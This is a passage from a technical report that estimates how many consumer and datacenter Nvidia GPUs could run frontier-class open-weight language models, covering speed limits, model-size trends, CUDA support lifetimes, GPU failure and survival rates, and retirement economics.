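That smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, has 27 billion parameters and takes about 17 GB at 4 bits, so it fits on a single gaming card. Unlike Mistral Large 4, it uses all its parameters for every token. Its maximum speed for one user is therefore the card's memory bandwidth divided by 17 GB. An RTX 5090 reads about 1,790 GB per second, which allows at most 105 tokens per second.

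Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* measured how close programs come to that limit. With vLLM, a program designed mainly for datacenters, one RTX 5090 generated about 20 tokens per second, a fifth of the limit. A rival program, SGLang, was almost three times as fast on the same card, which suggests nearly 60 tokens per second. The 4-bit files for these programs may be somewhat larger than 17 GB, which would lower the limit a little, but most of the gap between vLLM's speed and the limit must come from the software.

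Bandwidth limits two RTX 5090s to a combined speed of about 210 tokens per second. With vLLM they generated 70 to 80, and 100 to 110 with multi-token prediction, in which the model proposes several tokens and then checks them together. If the guesses are right, one pass through the parameters produces several tokens. The bandwidth limit then applies to passes instead of tokens, so better software can speed up old cards too.

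Long prompts caused more trouble. Another popular program, llama.cpp, could load the model on one RTX 5090 with its full context of 262,000 tokens, but took roughly 30 minutes to produce the first token. The RTX 4090 also slowed down sharply on long prompts, while the RTX 3090, the oldest of the three cards, did not. Tom's Hardware suspects a bug. The two 24 GB cards could handle about 112,000 tokens before running out of memory, and could do nothing else while running the model, not even draw the desktop.

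The same division gives Mistral Large 4 a limit of about 580 tokens per second for one user on eight A100s. Its 52 billion active parameters take 28 GB at 0.54 bytes each, and the eight GPUs read about 16,300 GB per second in total. The actual speed would be lower because the GPUs also have to exchange results at every layer, but even a tenth of the limit would be faster than most people read.

A model run on 25 linked gaming cards would usually be split so that each card holds a few of its layers. The cards then work in turn on each token, so a single user gets the memory bandwidth of only one card at a time. An RTX 3090 reads 936 GB per second, which limits the chain to at most 33 tokens per second before any network delay. That is slow for a program that writes long pieces of code, but usable for a conversation.

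### Six GPUs compared

The next table applies these calculations to six Nvidia GPUs. For the V100 and A100, it uses the versions with the most memory; both were also sold with half as much. Memory and bandwidth are the rated figures. For example, a database kept by the hardware vendor D-Central lists the H100's bandwidth as 3,350 GB per second. The speeds are theoretical limits for one user running Qwen3.8-27B at 4 bits. The last two columns list strong models of late 2026 whose weights fit in memory with some room for a conversation.

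| GPU | First sold | Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Speed limit (tokens/s) | One GPU | Eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 32 GB | 900 | 53 | Qwen3.8-27B, 6-bit | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, 8-bit |
| A100 | 2020 | 80 GB | 2,039 | 120 | Qwen3.8-27B, 16-bit | Mistral Large 4, 4-bit |
| H100 | 2022 | 80 GB | 3,350 | 197 | Qwen3.8-27B, 16-bit | Mistral Large 4, 4-bit |
| RTX 3090 | 2020 | 24 GB | 936 | 55 | Qwen3.8-27B, 4-bit | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, 4-bit |
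| RTX 4090 | 2022 | 24 GB | 1,008 | 59 | Qwen3.8-27B, 4-bit | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, 4-bit |
| RTX 5090 | 2025 | 32 GB | 1,792 | 105 | Qwen3.8-27B, 6-bit | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, 8-bit |

All six GPUs can hold the same 27-billion-parameter model. A newer or more expensive card runs it faster and at higher precision, and can handle longer conversations. The RTX 3090 and 4090 have the same amount of memory and almost the same bandwidth, so the 4090's faster arithmetic does little to speed up text generation for a single user.

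The gap between gaming and datacenter hardware widens when GPUs are used in groups of eight. Eight A100s can hold a trillion-parameter model, while eight 24 GB cards have only 192 GB of memory. One example of a model for the eight 24 GB cards is Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 125 billion parameters plus a lookup table of another 51 billion. It isn't clear that this model is much stronger than Qwen3.8-27B. The venture investor Tunguz notes that Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, one point more than GLM-5.2, a 753-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released two months earlier.

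Cards with even less memory can run large mixture-of-experts models if the computer has enough main memory. IT之家's *12GB 显存显卡跑 125B Qwen3.8 模型* describes Strata, a free program from an independent developer. Strata loads all the experts into main memory and keeps copies of the most frequently used ones on the card. A smaller model predicts the next tokens, and the large one checks them. On an RTX 5070 with 12 GB, in a computer with 64 GB of main memory, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next reportedly generated 94 tokens per second at 2 bits and 53 at 3 bits.

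The number of capable cards depends on how far models can be compressed and still be useful. The estimate of about 15 million large consumer cards sold from 2021 to 2025 includes only cards with at least 16 GB of memory. If models compressed to 2 or 3 bits are good enough for a task, some 12 GB cards should be counted too, and Nvidia has sold many of those.

### How many copies the datacenter stock could hold

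By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 4.3 million Hopper GPUs and 3.4 million Blackwell GPUs. If each copy of Mistral Large 4 takes eight Hopper GPUs, the Hopper stock could hold about 540,000 copies. Four Blackwell GPUs have 760 GB or more of memory, enough for one copy, so the Blackwell stock could hold another 850,000, for a total of about 1.4 million. Dividing the combined memory of both generations, 1.2 billion GB, by 640 GB per copy gives 1.9 million, but that assumes owners could split up servers in whatever way wastes the least memory.

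Both figures leave out A100s, chips from other designers, and chips sold in 2026. The total computing power sold roughly doubled between the end of 2025 and September 2026. If memory grew as fast, the stock could now hold about 3 million copies. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs 24 Hopper GPUs per copy, so the Hopper GPUs alone could hold about 180,000 copies of that model.

Most of these GPUs are used for other work, so the estimate is an upper bound. Even so, memory won't limit the number of people who could run a frontier-class open model on ungoverned chips. If owners retired 99% of the Hopper GPUs, the rest could still hold more than 5,000 copies of Mistral Large 4.

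The work each copy can do varies far more between GPU generations than memory does. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports how many AI agents each GPU could serve at once in a test with DeepSeek V4 Pro, another large Chinese open model. An H200 served 1.4 agents, and a GB300, which is a B300 in a rack of 72 linked GPUs, served 57.5. The figures come from Nvidia, which has an interest in selling the newer chip.

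At those rates, eight H200s serve 11 agents and eight GB300s serve 460. If all 4.3 million Hopper GPUs matched the H200, they could serve about 6 million agents, while the 1.5 million B300s could serve 86 million. The Hopper GPUs would then provide only 7% of the combined capacity, despite outnumbering the B300s almost three to one. The comparison is rough because many Hopper GPUs are slower than the H200 and not all B300s are in such racks.

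Newer chips have an advantage partly because they can calculate directly with 4-bit numbers. *Qwen3.5 397B on AgentX*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, found that a B300 delivered 12 times the performance per dollar of an H100, but the B300 was using 4-bit numbers and the H100 8-bit ones. SemiAnalysis defends the comparison as reflecting what an operator could deploy on each chip, but notes that it doesn't isolate the effect of the hardware.

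Old datacenter GPUs quickly become less important for large-scale use as new ones arrive, but one old server is still enough for a small group that needs only a few agents.

### Leading models outgrow old servers

Leading open models have grown steeply in size since 2023. The table gives prominent examples, including two that SemiAnalysis uses to trace how open models caught up with closed ones. The figures for Mistral Large 3 come from Mistral AI, and the active parameter count for Kimi K3.1 Pro comes from Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The last column shows how much data the GPUs must read for each token.

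| Model | Weights released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Weights at about 4 bits | Read per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 70 billion | 70 billion | 38 GB | 38 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion | 219 GB | 219 GB |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 675 billion | 41 billion | 365 GB | 22 GB |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1 trillion | 52 billion | 540 GB | 28 GB |
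| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1,560 GB | 58 GB |

Kimi K3 had 2.8 trillion parameters when Moonshot AI released its weights in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). That is 40 times as many as Llama 2 70B had three years earlier, or growth by a factor of 3.4 a year. The growth comes in jumps, since Kimi K3.1 Pro, which followed in November, was the same size as Kimi K3. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) still called Kimi K3.1 Pro the largest open model in the world.

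Server memory has grown more slowly. Eight A100s have 640 GB, and eight B300s, which came out about five years after the 80 GB A100, have roughly 2,300 GB. Memory therefore grew 3.6 times in five years, about as much as the leading models grow in one year. In 2024, one A100 server could hold the largest model in the table, and the largest now needs three. If models grow as much in the next two years as they did in the two years between Llama 3.1 405B and Kimi K3, the largest open model of late 2028 will need about 17 A100 servers, or 136 GPUs. A company or a university could still assemble that many, but a hobbyist probably couldn't.

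Llama 3.1 405B reads all its parameters for each token, which at 4 bits limits eight A100s to about 75 tokens per second. Kimi K3.1 Pro is seven times as large but reads only about a quarter as much data per token. The shift to mixtures of experts has therefore made memory a bigger obstacle for old GPUs and speed a smaller one. Old GPUs with a lot of memory, which are mainly in datacenters, benefit most.

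### Small models close much of the gap

The faster small models improve, the sooner old cards can reach a fixed standard. Epoch AI measured this improvement for a single gaming card between 2023 and August 2025.

Epoch AI calculated the largest model that a card could hold at 4 bits with a context of about 8,000 tokens. The limit was about 27 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090. Epoch AI then fitted one trend line to the scores of the best open models within those limits and another to those of the best models of any kind, and measured how many months apart the lines were on average.

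| Test | Average lag of models that fit one gaming card |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning questions) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 7.4 months |
| LMArena (users' preferences between answers) | 12.4 months |

LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B, released in July 2025, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, close to the 75% of OpenAI's o1 from December 2024. Among models that can run on a 24 GB card, the score rose from 36% with Google's Gemma 2 27B in June 2024 to 69% with Microsoft's Phi 4 Reasoning Plus in April 2025. The RTX 3090, released in 2020, has 24 GB of memory, so its owner could have gotten this improvement by downloading the newer model.

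The true lag is probably longer than these averages. Epoch AI cautions that developers are more likely to optimize small models for particular benchmarks, which can raise their scores and make the lag look shorter. The lag is longest on LMArena, where users compare answers to their own questions, so developers cannot prepare for a fixed set. However, small models were gaining 125 points a year on LMArena, compared with 80 for frontier models.

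Long answers were another problem. Epoch AI noted that some models wrote 20,000 tokens per answer. Under its assumptions, this would have raised the cache from about 7 GB to 16 GB, leaving room on an RTX 4090 for a model of only about 11 billion parameters. Newer model designs have largely solved this. In Tom's Hardware's test, Qwen3.8-27B handled 112,000 tokens in the roughly 7 GB that its weights left free on a 24 GB card. That is less than a tenth of the cache per token that Epoch AI had assumed.

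The lag seems to have stayed short in 2026, though the evidence is less direct. Epoch AI found that since January the best open models of any size had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its capability index. In Raschka's tracker, most open models are two to six months behind at release, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is 64 days behind. If GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the best closed models, then Qwen3.8-27B, which matched it two months later, was about six months behind, at the short end of the earlier range.

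The four-month figure and the match with GLM-5.2 come from different indexes, and benchmark scores may overstate open models' abilities. CafeF reports that on GDPx, a test of professional tasks in areas such as finance and law that SemiAnalysis published in November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 12% of the tasks, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash 5.4% and GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, 2.7%. Open models that are a few months behind on general benchmarks can therefore be further behind on work that people would pay for. In cyberattack and defence skills, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models.

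Laptops show the same improvement. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* found that the best models a MacBook Pro could run rose from 10 to 47 on the Artificial Analysis index in the 24 months to May 2026. The article describes this as doubling every 10.7 months, but a model that scores 40 isn't necessarily twice as capable as one that scores 20.

### More reasoning per parameter, but not more facts

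*Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), a paper by researchers at Tsinghua University, proposes a general rule for this kind of progress. It defines a model's capability density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match that model's performance, divided by the number that model actually has. A model with 10 billion parameters that performs like a reference model with 20 billion has a density of 2.

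The Tsinghua group fitted an exponential trend to 29 open models. *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) restates the result as the highest density doubling about every 3.3 months, or growing roughly 12-fold in a year. At that rate, a 27-billion-parameter model would match Mistral Large 4 after 5.2 doublings, or 17 months, and Kimi K3.1 Pro after 22 months. Any working 24 GB card could then run a model as capable as those that now need one or more servers.

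That forecast assumes that benchmarks measure everything that matters. The Tsinghua paper acknowledges that nobody can yet measure a model's absolute capability, so it relies on relative scores from widely used tests. Qwen3.8-27B's score is a reason for caution, because it matched that of GLM-5.2, a model 28 times its size, after only two months, while the densing law would predict 16. GLM-5.2 may have used its parameters inefficiently, but the index may also reward skills that small models are especially good at.

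*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested whether the rule also applies to knowledge of facts. The study covered 100 open-weight models from September 2023 to June 2026 and modelled their accuracy on factual questions as:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × log₁₀(parameters) + β₂ × months

Here β₁ is the gain from ten times as many parameters, and β₂ is the monthly gain at constant size. The study estimated β₁ at about 0.149, or 15 percentage points. If density doubled every 3.5 months, β₂ would be 0.149 × log₁₀(2) ÷ 3.5, or about 1.3 percentage points a month. The measured value was 0.13 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

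Models of the same size had therefore improved at reasoning but not at remembering facts. The estimate implies that a 27-billion-parameter model will score about 23 percentage points below Mistral Large 4 and 30 below Kimi K3.1 Pro on such questions, however recently it was trained.

This limits what old gaming cards will eventually be able to do. A small model may learn to write code or solve mathematical problems as well as today's largest open models, because those tasks depend mostly on reasoning. It will probably remain worse at tasks that need many obscure facts. Its owner can partly make up for this by letting it search relevant documents, if they are available. If a dangerous ability depends on rare knowledge that isn't easy to look up, far fewer consumer GPUs may become able to run a model with that ability than the densing law suggests.

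### When software support ends

Memory and bandwidth only help if current programs still run on the chip. Most AI programs control Nvidia GPUs through CUDA, the company's programming software. CUDA 13, released in August 2025, dropped support for the Maxwell, Pascal and Volta generations, which date from 2014 to 2017. This includes the V100, a Volta chip. Nvidia's 580 series of drivers is also the last to support these GPUs.

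An owner can keep using a V100 by staying with that driver and an earlier version of CUDA. Programs and models that already work on it will continue to work. New models are harder to run because a new design usually needs new code in the program that runs it, and somebody has to keep that program compatible with the older CUDA. Volunteers can do this for llama.cpp because its source code is public. llama.cpp can also run on GPUs through Vulkan, a graphics interface that doesn't depend on CUDA. The hardware table therefore shows which models fit in the V100's memory, but getting a new one to run may take considerable work.

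The A100 and RTX 3090, both from 2020, are much better able to run recent models. Tom's Hardware loaded an August 2026 model on an RTX 3090 without trouble. Nvidia lists the A100 for Mistral Large 3 in a 4-bit format, although the chip can't calculate directly in that format. According to Mistral AI, vLLM handles this by using a different method on A100s and H100s. The model then takes up less memory than it would at 8 bits but runs no faster.

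CUDA 13 ended support for Nvidia's Maxwell generation about eleven years after it went on sale, for Pascal after about nine years and for Volta after about eight. If Nvidia keeps to that range, it will drop the A100 and RTX 3090 between 2028 and 2031, the H100 and RTX 4090 between 2030 and 2033, and the RTX 5090 between 2033 and 2036. This forecast rests on only three generations, and Nvidia could drop the next ones sooner. But copies of the old software would remain, so a GPU that runs a model with dangerous abilities before support ends could keep running it afterwards.

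## Failure records: how long GPUs physically last

Old software can keep an old GPU useful only while the chip works. Operators of large clusters have published a lot about GPU faults, but they mostly count interrupted jobs, because an interruption costs them money whether or not the chip has permanently failed. The installed base shrinks only when a GPU stops working and nobody repairs it. That happens much less often, and few operators publish how many GPUs they lose this way.

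### Llama 3 and the 9% estimate

The best-known failure rate for H100s comes from Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 of them. During a 54-day period, the job stopped unexpectedly 419 times. According to Shilov, in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, GPU faults, including faults in the links between GPUs, caused 148 of the stops, and faults in the GPUs' memory caused 72. He puts the annual failure rate at about 9%, which follows from dividing the faults by the number of GPUs and scaling up to a year:

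(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 9.1%

The count of 148 GPU faults may be wrong. The article gives it as 30.1% of the 419 stops, but 148 is 35% of 419. If the percentage is right, there were about 126 GPU faults and the rate is 8.2%.

Shilov also triples the annual rate to get 27% over three years. But each year's failures come only from the GPUs still working, so a loss of 9% a year leaves 0.91 × 0.91 × 0.91, or 75%, after three years, which is a loss of 25%. The difference is larger over ten years, when simple multiplication gives a loss of 90% and compounding gives 61%.

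A bigger problem is that an interruption doesn't necessarily mean the GPU has died. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from failures during training, points out that many interrupted jobs can restart on the same hardware. For example, a memory error can end the program using the faulty memory but leave the GPU able to run another without a reset. Some failures that the paper classes as fatal need only a reset for the GPU to work again. The 9% figure is therefore best treated as a high estimate of the share of new H100s that die each year.

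The figure also depends on how the operator handles faults. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) gives data from a newer job on about 32,000 GPUs, which had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. Memory faults caused 22.9% of them and faulty GPU compute 7.4%. If each server held eight GPUs, the equivalent annual rate is:

2.3 × (22.9% + 7.4%) × 365 ÷ 8,000 ≈ 3.2%

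Faulty GPU compute had once been the leading cause of interruptions, but engineers fixed specific problems and quickly isolated malfunctioning GPUs. Isolating a GPU stops it from interrupting more jobs but doesn't repair it, so some of the improvement may have come from removing bad chips. Even so, the same kind of calculation gives 9% for one large job and 3% for another, and most of the faults in either job may have left the GPU usable.

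### Other clusters: many errors, few dead GPUs

Meta has also published 11 months of data from two research clusters with about 16,000 and 8,000 A100s, both more than 80% utilized. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) reports 6.50 failures per 1,000 server-days on the larger cluster and 2.34 on the smaller one. With eight GPUs per server, those rates equal about 30 and 11 failures per 100 GPUs each year.

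Many of those failures came from network links, file systems and software, so they can't all be counted as GPU deaths. The failure rate on the larger cluster also varied from about 2.5 to 17.5 per 1,000 server-days. In late 2023, the main cause of failures was a driver bug, which engineers then fixed. Kokolis and colleagues distinguish temporary faults from permanent ones that require repair or replacement, but they report GPU replacements only as a ratio. Relative to its size, the larger cluster needed about three times as many swaps as the smaller one.

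They also searched for "lemon nodes", servers that kept causing jobs to fail after the usual checks and repairs. They found 40 among roughly 3,000 servers and traced 28% of the faults in those 40 to GPUs. That would be about 11 servers, although ordinary repairs had presumably already caught many bad GPUs.

IBM's figures look much worse. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month in IBM's AI clusters and says many failures require repair by the vendor. If every failure were permanent, IBM would lose 22% to 46% of its hardware each year. But these rates cover hardware in general, not just GPUs, and repaired machines remain part of the installed base.

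Error counts can be misleading, as data from a smaller cluster shows. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers Delta, a research supercomputer at the University of Illinois, from January 2022 to May 2024. Its 848 datacenter GPUs, a mix of A100s and less powerful A40s, logged 63,253 errors in 855 days. Nearly 39,000 of these were memory errors that the hardware failed to contain, and a single GPU caused 99% of them.

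Only six of the 848 GPUs, or 0.7%, had double-bit errors, in which two bits of stored data are wrong and the chip's error correction can't restore them. Most of these errors occurred during testing, and the operators probably replaced the GPUs. In 31 other cases, a GPU lost its connection to the server, which can result from a driver problem, a loose contact or a broken card. If all 31 cases and all six GPUs with double-bit errors had led to replacements, the loss would have been 1.9% a year. A few more dead GPUs could have caused some of the other errors, but Delta's operators cleared most of those errors by resetting the GPU or restarting the server. Delta's A100s were busy only about half the time, so GPUs in a commercial fleet might fail more often.

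Used GPUs can also be reliable. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s that its builders used to run language models. In one year they recorded 58 incidents and fixed 50 of them by restarting a program or a server. The other eight required new parts: five processors, two network cards and one GPU. The paper's annual device failure rate of 6.25% includes all eight, but the rate for GPUs alone was 0.8%. Because only one GPU failed, the true rate could be as high as about 4%. The builders had tested and sorted the cards beforehand, so the result applies only to used GPUs that somebody has checked.

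### Titan: following GPUs for six years

The best survival data come from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that ran from 2012 to 2019 with 18,688 Nvidia GPUs. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) covers more than 100,000 GPU-years of operation. Titan's operators tracked GPUs by serial number, so researchers could see how long each one worked before it failed or was removed.

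*A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) examines the 19,319 GPUs that Oak Ridge had installed before 2016. It counts double-bit memory errors and lost connections to the server as failures. Both were signs of failing resistors on the GPU's circuit board, and they often led to replacement. In total, 22% of the GPUs failed, 3,093 with memory errors and another 1,127 with lost connections.

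Dividing those 4,220 failures by 100,000 GPU-years gives a failure rate of roughly 4% a year. The older GPUs probably failed at a somewhat higher rate, because the 100,000 GPU-years include GPUs installed later, few of which failed.

The 22% can't be treated as the share of GPUs that would fail over Titan's whole life. Titan had room for 18,688 GPUs but used more than 30,000 in total, so at least 11,000 were replacements, far more than the number of recorded failures. The operators evidently removed thousands of GPUs that still worked, probably when they corrected the fault in the circuit boards, and some of those would have failed later.

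The blog post *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* gives survival rates for the coolest part of Titan. Each cabinet had three cages stacked vertically, and cold air entered at the bottom. Over 95% of the GPUs in the bottom cage survived for three years. After six years, over 90% of GPUs had survived in that cage's two lowest positions and over 60% in its highest positions.

The totals from Min and colleagues fit this pattern but don't confirm the exact percentages. *SSH-Net* (2026), a more recent analysis of the same data, confirms that GPUs in the top cage survived less well than those in the bottom cage, for both types of failure. The post's percentages therefore describe the best-cooled third of the machine and would overstate how well GPUs survived across the whole machine.

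A 90% survival rate over six years means losing an average of 1.7% of the remaining GPUs each year, and a 60% survival rate means losing 8.2%. Annual failure rates could therefore differ almost fivefold between GPUs of the same model in the same cage.

### Early failure, steady failure and wear-out

The failure rate of many products follows a "bathtub curve" as they age. It starts high because some units have manufacturing or installation defects, falls to a fairly steady level, and rises again as parts wear out. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) notes that Backblaze, a company that stores data on large numbers of hard drives, described such a pattern in 2013. The numbers for hard drives don't apply to GPUs, because hard drives have moving parts and GPUs have none apart from any fans.

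Newly installed GPUs seem to have many early faults. *GPU Useful Life*, an anonymous compilation, cites Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis as saying that 15% of deployed Blackwell GPUs have to be returned to the manufacturer. The compilation treats these as early failures that testing can catch. The figure is second-hand, and returned GPUs may be repaired or replaced, so it doesn't mean that the Blackwell stock shrinks by 15%. In *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, Patel and Nishball (2025) also reported that Nvidia's 72-GPU Blackwell racks were unreliable, with problems including downtime from the backplane that connects the GPUs. A backplane failure can stop a whole rack without damaging the GPUs.

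Failures can become less frequent as operators gain experience with a new GPU model. When Meta added AMD's MI350X GPUs to a fleet that had used only Nvidia's, its engineers had to deal with new memory faults and silent calculation errors. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that the rate of training failures has since fallen by more than half from its peak and is approaching that of Meta's Nvidia GPUs.

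Evidence of wear-out comes mainly from Titan. Lost connections were most common at around 3.5 years. Memory errors also peaked at about that age and again later, which led Min and colleagues to suggest that the errors had two separate causes. A cheap part such as a resistor can therefore end the life of an expensive GPU while the silicon still works, and can do so in thousands of cards at about the same time. Some commenters quoted in *GPU Useful Life* expect GPUs to last 10 years physically, with capacitors as the limit, but this assumes that no defective part fails sooner.

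An average annual failure rate doesn't show these changes. Suppose 5% of a batch of GPUs fails in the first year, then 2% of those still working fail in each of the next four years and 10% in each of the two after that. The share still working after seven years is 0.95 × 0.98⁴ × 0.90², or 71%. A steady loss of 4.8% a year would give the same result, but someone who watched the batch only from its second to its fifth year would expect a loss of 2% a year.

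Ostrouchov and colleagues found that GPU reliability on Titan depended on how well heat could escape, and that it varied with details of the cooling system and job scheduling. Cui and colleagues note that repeated heating and cooling can damage the contact between a GPU and its server. A GPU that stays hot may avoid some of that damage while its other parts age faster.

**Utilization.** Kokolis and colleagues suggest that heavier workloads may explain why Meta's larger cluster needed three times as many GPU swaps. The two clusters were busy for nearly the same share of the time, 83% and 85%, so the type of work may matter more than the hours of use. The comparison can't separate the effect of workload from the effects of other differences between the clusters.

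Recent datacenter GPUs can repair some memory faults themselves by replacing a bad row with a spare. A100s and A40s can do this up to 512 times, whereas earlier generations could retire only 64 faulty pages of memory. A technician can also move a healthy GPU out of a server whose processor has failed. This may get harder with Blackwell, because Kokolis and colleagues expect the unit of repair to change from a server to a rack.

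Newer GPUs may also have more faults because they have more memory. *Leto* cites a study in which uncorrectable memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent on H100s with 96 GB as on A100s with 40 GB. The H100s had 2.4 times as much memory, which would explain most of the difference if errors rise in proportion to capacity. However, better fault containment means fewer of these errors disable a GPU.

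### Do datacenter GPUs last only one to three years?

According to a much-repeated claim, datacenter GPUs have a far shorter life. In October 2024, an anonymous technology investor called Tech Fund posted a quotation from an unnamed "GenAI principal architect" at Alphabet, Google's parent company. As Shilov reported it, the architect said that a GPU at 60% to 70% utilization would usually survive one or two years, and three at most. Shilov couldn't verify the architect's identity, but found the claim plausible because these chips consume 700 watts or more.

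*AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* suggests that the quotation came from Tegus, a company that pays industry insiders hundreds of dollars an hour to answer questions. The post argues that such interviews reward people for sounding certain, even about things they don't know. It also calls it odd that an architect with access to Google's failure rates would offer a loose guess instead.

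The Llama 3 data provide some evidence against the claim. If H100s failed steadily and lasted two years on average, Meta would have lost about 1,200 of its 16,384 GPUs in 54 days. GPU and memory faults caused only 220 interruptions, many of which probably didn't involve a dead GPU. The claim could still be right if H100s start to wear out in large numbers after their first year, because a 54-day record wouldn't show that.

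Older GPUs did not behave that way. Delta's A100s and A40s showed no sign of mass failure in more than two years, and most of Titan's GPUs lasted more than three years. The blog post adds some weaker evidence, including Google's statement that it has eight-year-old TPUs running at full utilization and a forum comment that a university cluster lost less than 20% of its GPUs in six years, which would be at most 3.7% a year.

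H100s and Blackwell GPUs draw more power than Titan's GPUs did, and they could have shorter lives. But for them to last three years at most, they would have to fail many times faster than the GPUs in any of these fleets. The three-year claim rests on one anonymous person's estimate, which is a poor basis for expecting the GPUs already sold without governance features to disappear by themselves.

Epoch AI's assumed lifespan of three to six years is easier to reconcile with the evidence. It makes more sense as the time a datacenter keeps a chip than as an average physical lifetime. That time depends on running costs and newer alternatives as well as on failures. If GPUs physically lasted three to six years on average and failed at a steady rate, 17% to 33% would fail each year, well above the rates from Titan or Delta. Epoch AI uses the range only to justify starting its count in 2022.

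### Consumer cards leave few records

Nobody runs thousands of gaming cards in one place and publishes six years of failure records, as Oak Ridge did for Titan's GPUs. The closest substitute is data from companies that sell computers. Puget Systems, an American PC builder, has used its failure logs to compare generations of graphics cards, based on sales of just under 2,000 cards a year. A 2% failure rate would mean about 40 failures a year, enough for a reasonable estimate. Puget Systems warns that it sells more mid-range and high-end cards than most builders, which probably makes its failure rates higher than normal.

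Such logs capture early failures best, because customers have a reason to report a broken card while it is under warranty. When a card fails after six years, its owner usually stores it or throws it away without reporting the failure. Retailers' return rates have the same weakness, and they can also include working cards that buyers didn't want.

Many cryptocurrency-mining cards ran day and night, and the blog post on GPU lifetimes observes that years-old ones still seem to work. Tests of used mining cards can show whether the survivors still perform well, but not how many of the original cards survived, because cards that died while mining never reach the second-hand market.

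Without better data, it is unclear whether consumer GPUs last longer than datacenter GPUs. A card used for games two hours a day runs for only 8% of the hours in a year, which should slow wear. But it heats up and cools down with every session, it may sit in a dusty case, and its owner is less likely than a datacenter to have it repaired. A card bought to run language models all day still has most of these disadvantages, without the benefit of light use.

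### Annual loss rates

The following estimates cover permanent physical failure only. They don't include working GPUs that owners scrap because newer ones are cheaper to run.

| Class | Estimate | Annual loss | Still working after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datacenter GPU | Low | 1% | 95% |
| Datacenter GPU | Central | 3% | 86% |
| Datacenter GPU | High | 9% | 62% |
| Consumer GPU | Low | 1% | 95% |
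| Consumer GPU | Central | 4% | 82% |
| Consumer GPU | High | 10% | 59% |

The low datacenter rate is close to the rate for the second-hand V100s and slightly below the rates for Delta and for Titan's coolest positions. It is realistic for well-cooled GPUs that have survived the early-failure period. The high rate counts every GPU and memory interruption in the Llama 3 run as a permanent failure, which is surely too pessimistic for that fleet. It is still a useful upper estimate because GPUs in the hotter positions of Titan's bottom cage may have failed almost as fast.

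The central rate of 3% is a judgement. It falls between the 1.9% calculated for Delta, whose GPUs had lighter use, and Titan's average of roughly 4%, which included a defective part. The evidence moderately supports the range of 1% to 9% for a GPU's first few years. Support is weaker for H100s and Blackwell GPUs after their second year, because the H100 data here come from short training runs or newly installed machines.

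There is little direct evidence for the consumer rates. They are based on the datacenter rates, but the central estimate is slightly higher because owners probably repair fewer cards after the warranty ends. A careful survey of cards sold in 2020 could easily change the central estimate to 2% or 6%. For both consumer and datacenter GPUs, the estimates are least reliable after about six years, when Titan's record ends and wear could push losses well above the average.

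## Retirement and price records: when owners give GPUs up and who gets them next

If only about 3% of datacenter GPUs fail each year, most will still work when their first owner no longer wants them. Owners then decide what to do with them mainly on financial grounds. An owner may keep using a GPU after its book value reaches zero, or may give up a working one because a newer chip would earn more. A GPU that has been given up can run for years at another company.

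### Failed, written off or not worth running

Companies spread the price of equipment over its expected life as a yearly cost called depreciation. With an assumed life of six years, a $30,000 H100 adds $5,000 a year to its owner's costs on paper. From the seventh year on, the GPU is fully written off and adds no more depreciation, but it still works as well as before.

A GPU stops being worth running when its income no longer covers its running costs. The purchase price doesn't matter at that point, because the owner has already spent it. For an A100, the largest running cost that is easy to calculate is electricity. Nvidia's eight-GPU A100 server draws up to 6.5 kilowatts, or 0.81 per GPU, including processors and fans. In a cost model of American datacenters, Epoch AI uses an electricity price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and adds 14% for cooling and other overhead. An A100 at full power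 then costs:

0.81 kW × 1.14 × 8.34 cents ≈ 7.7 cents an hour

Staff, repairs and space also cost money. If they cost twice as much as the electricity, the total is about 23 cents an hour. If an A100 is rented only half the time, its owner would need to charge up to 46 cents per rented hour to cover these costs.

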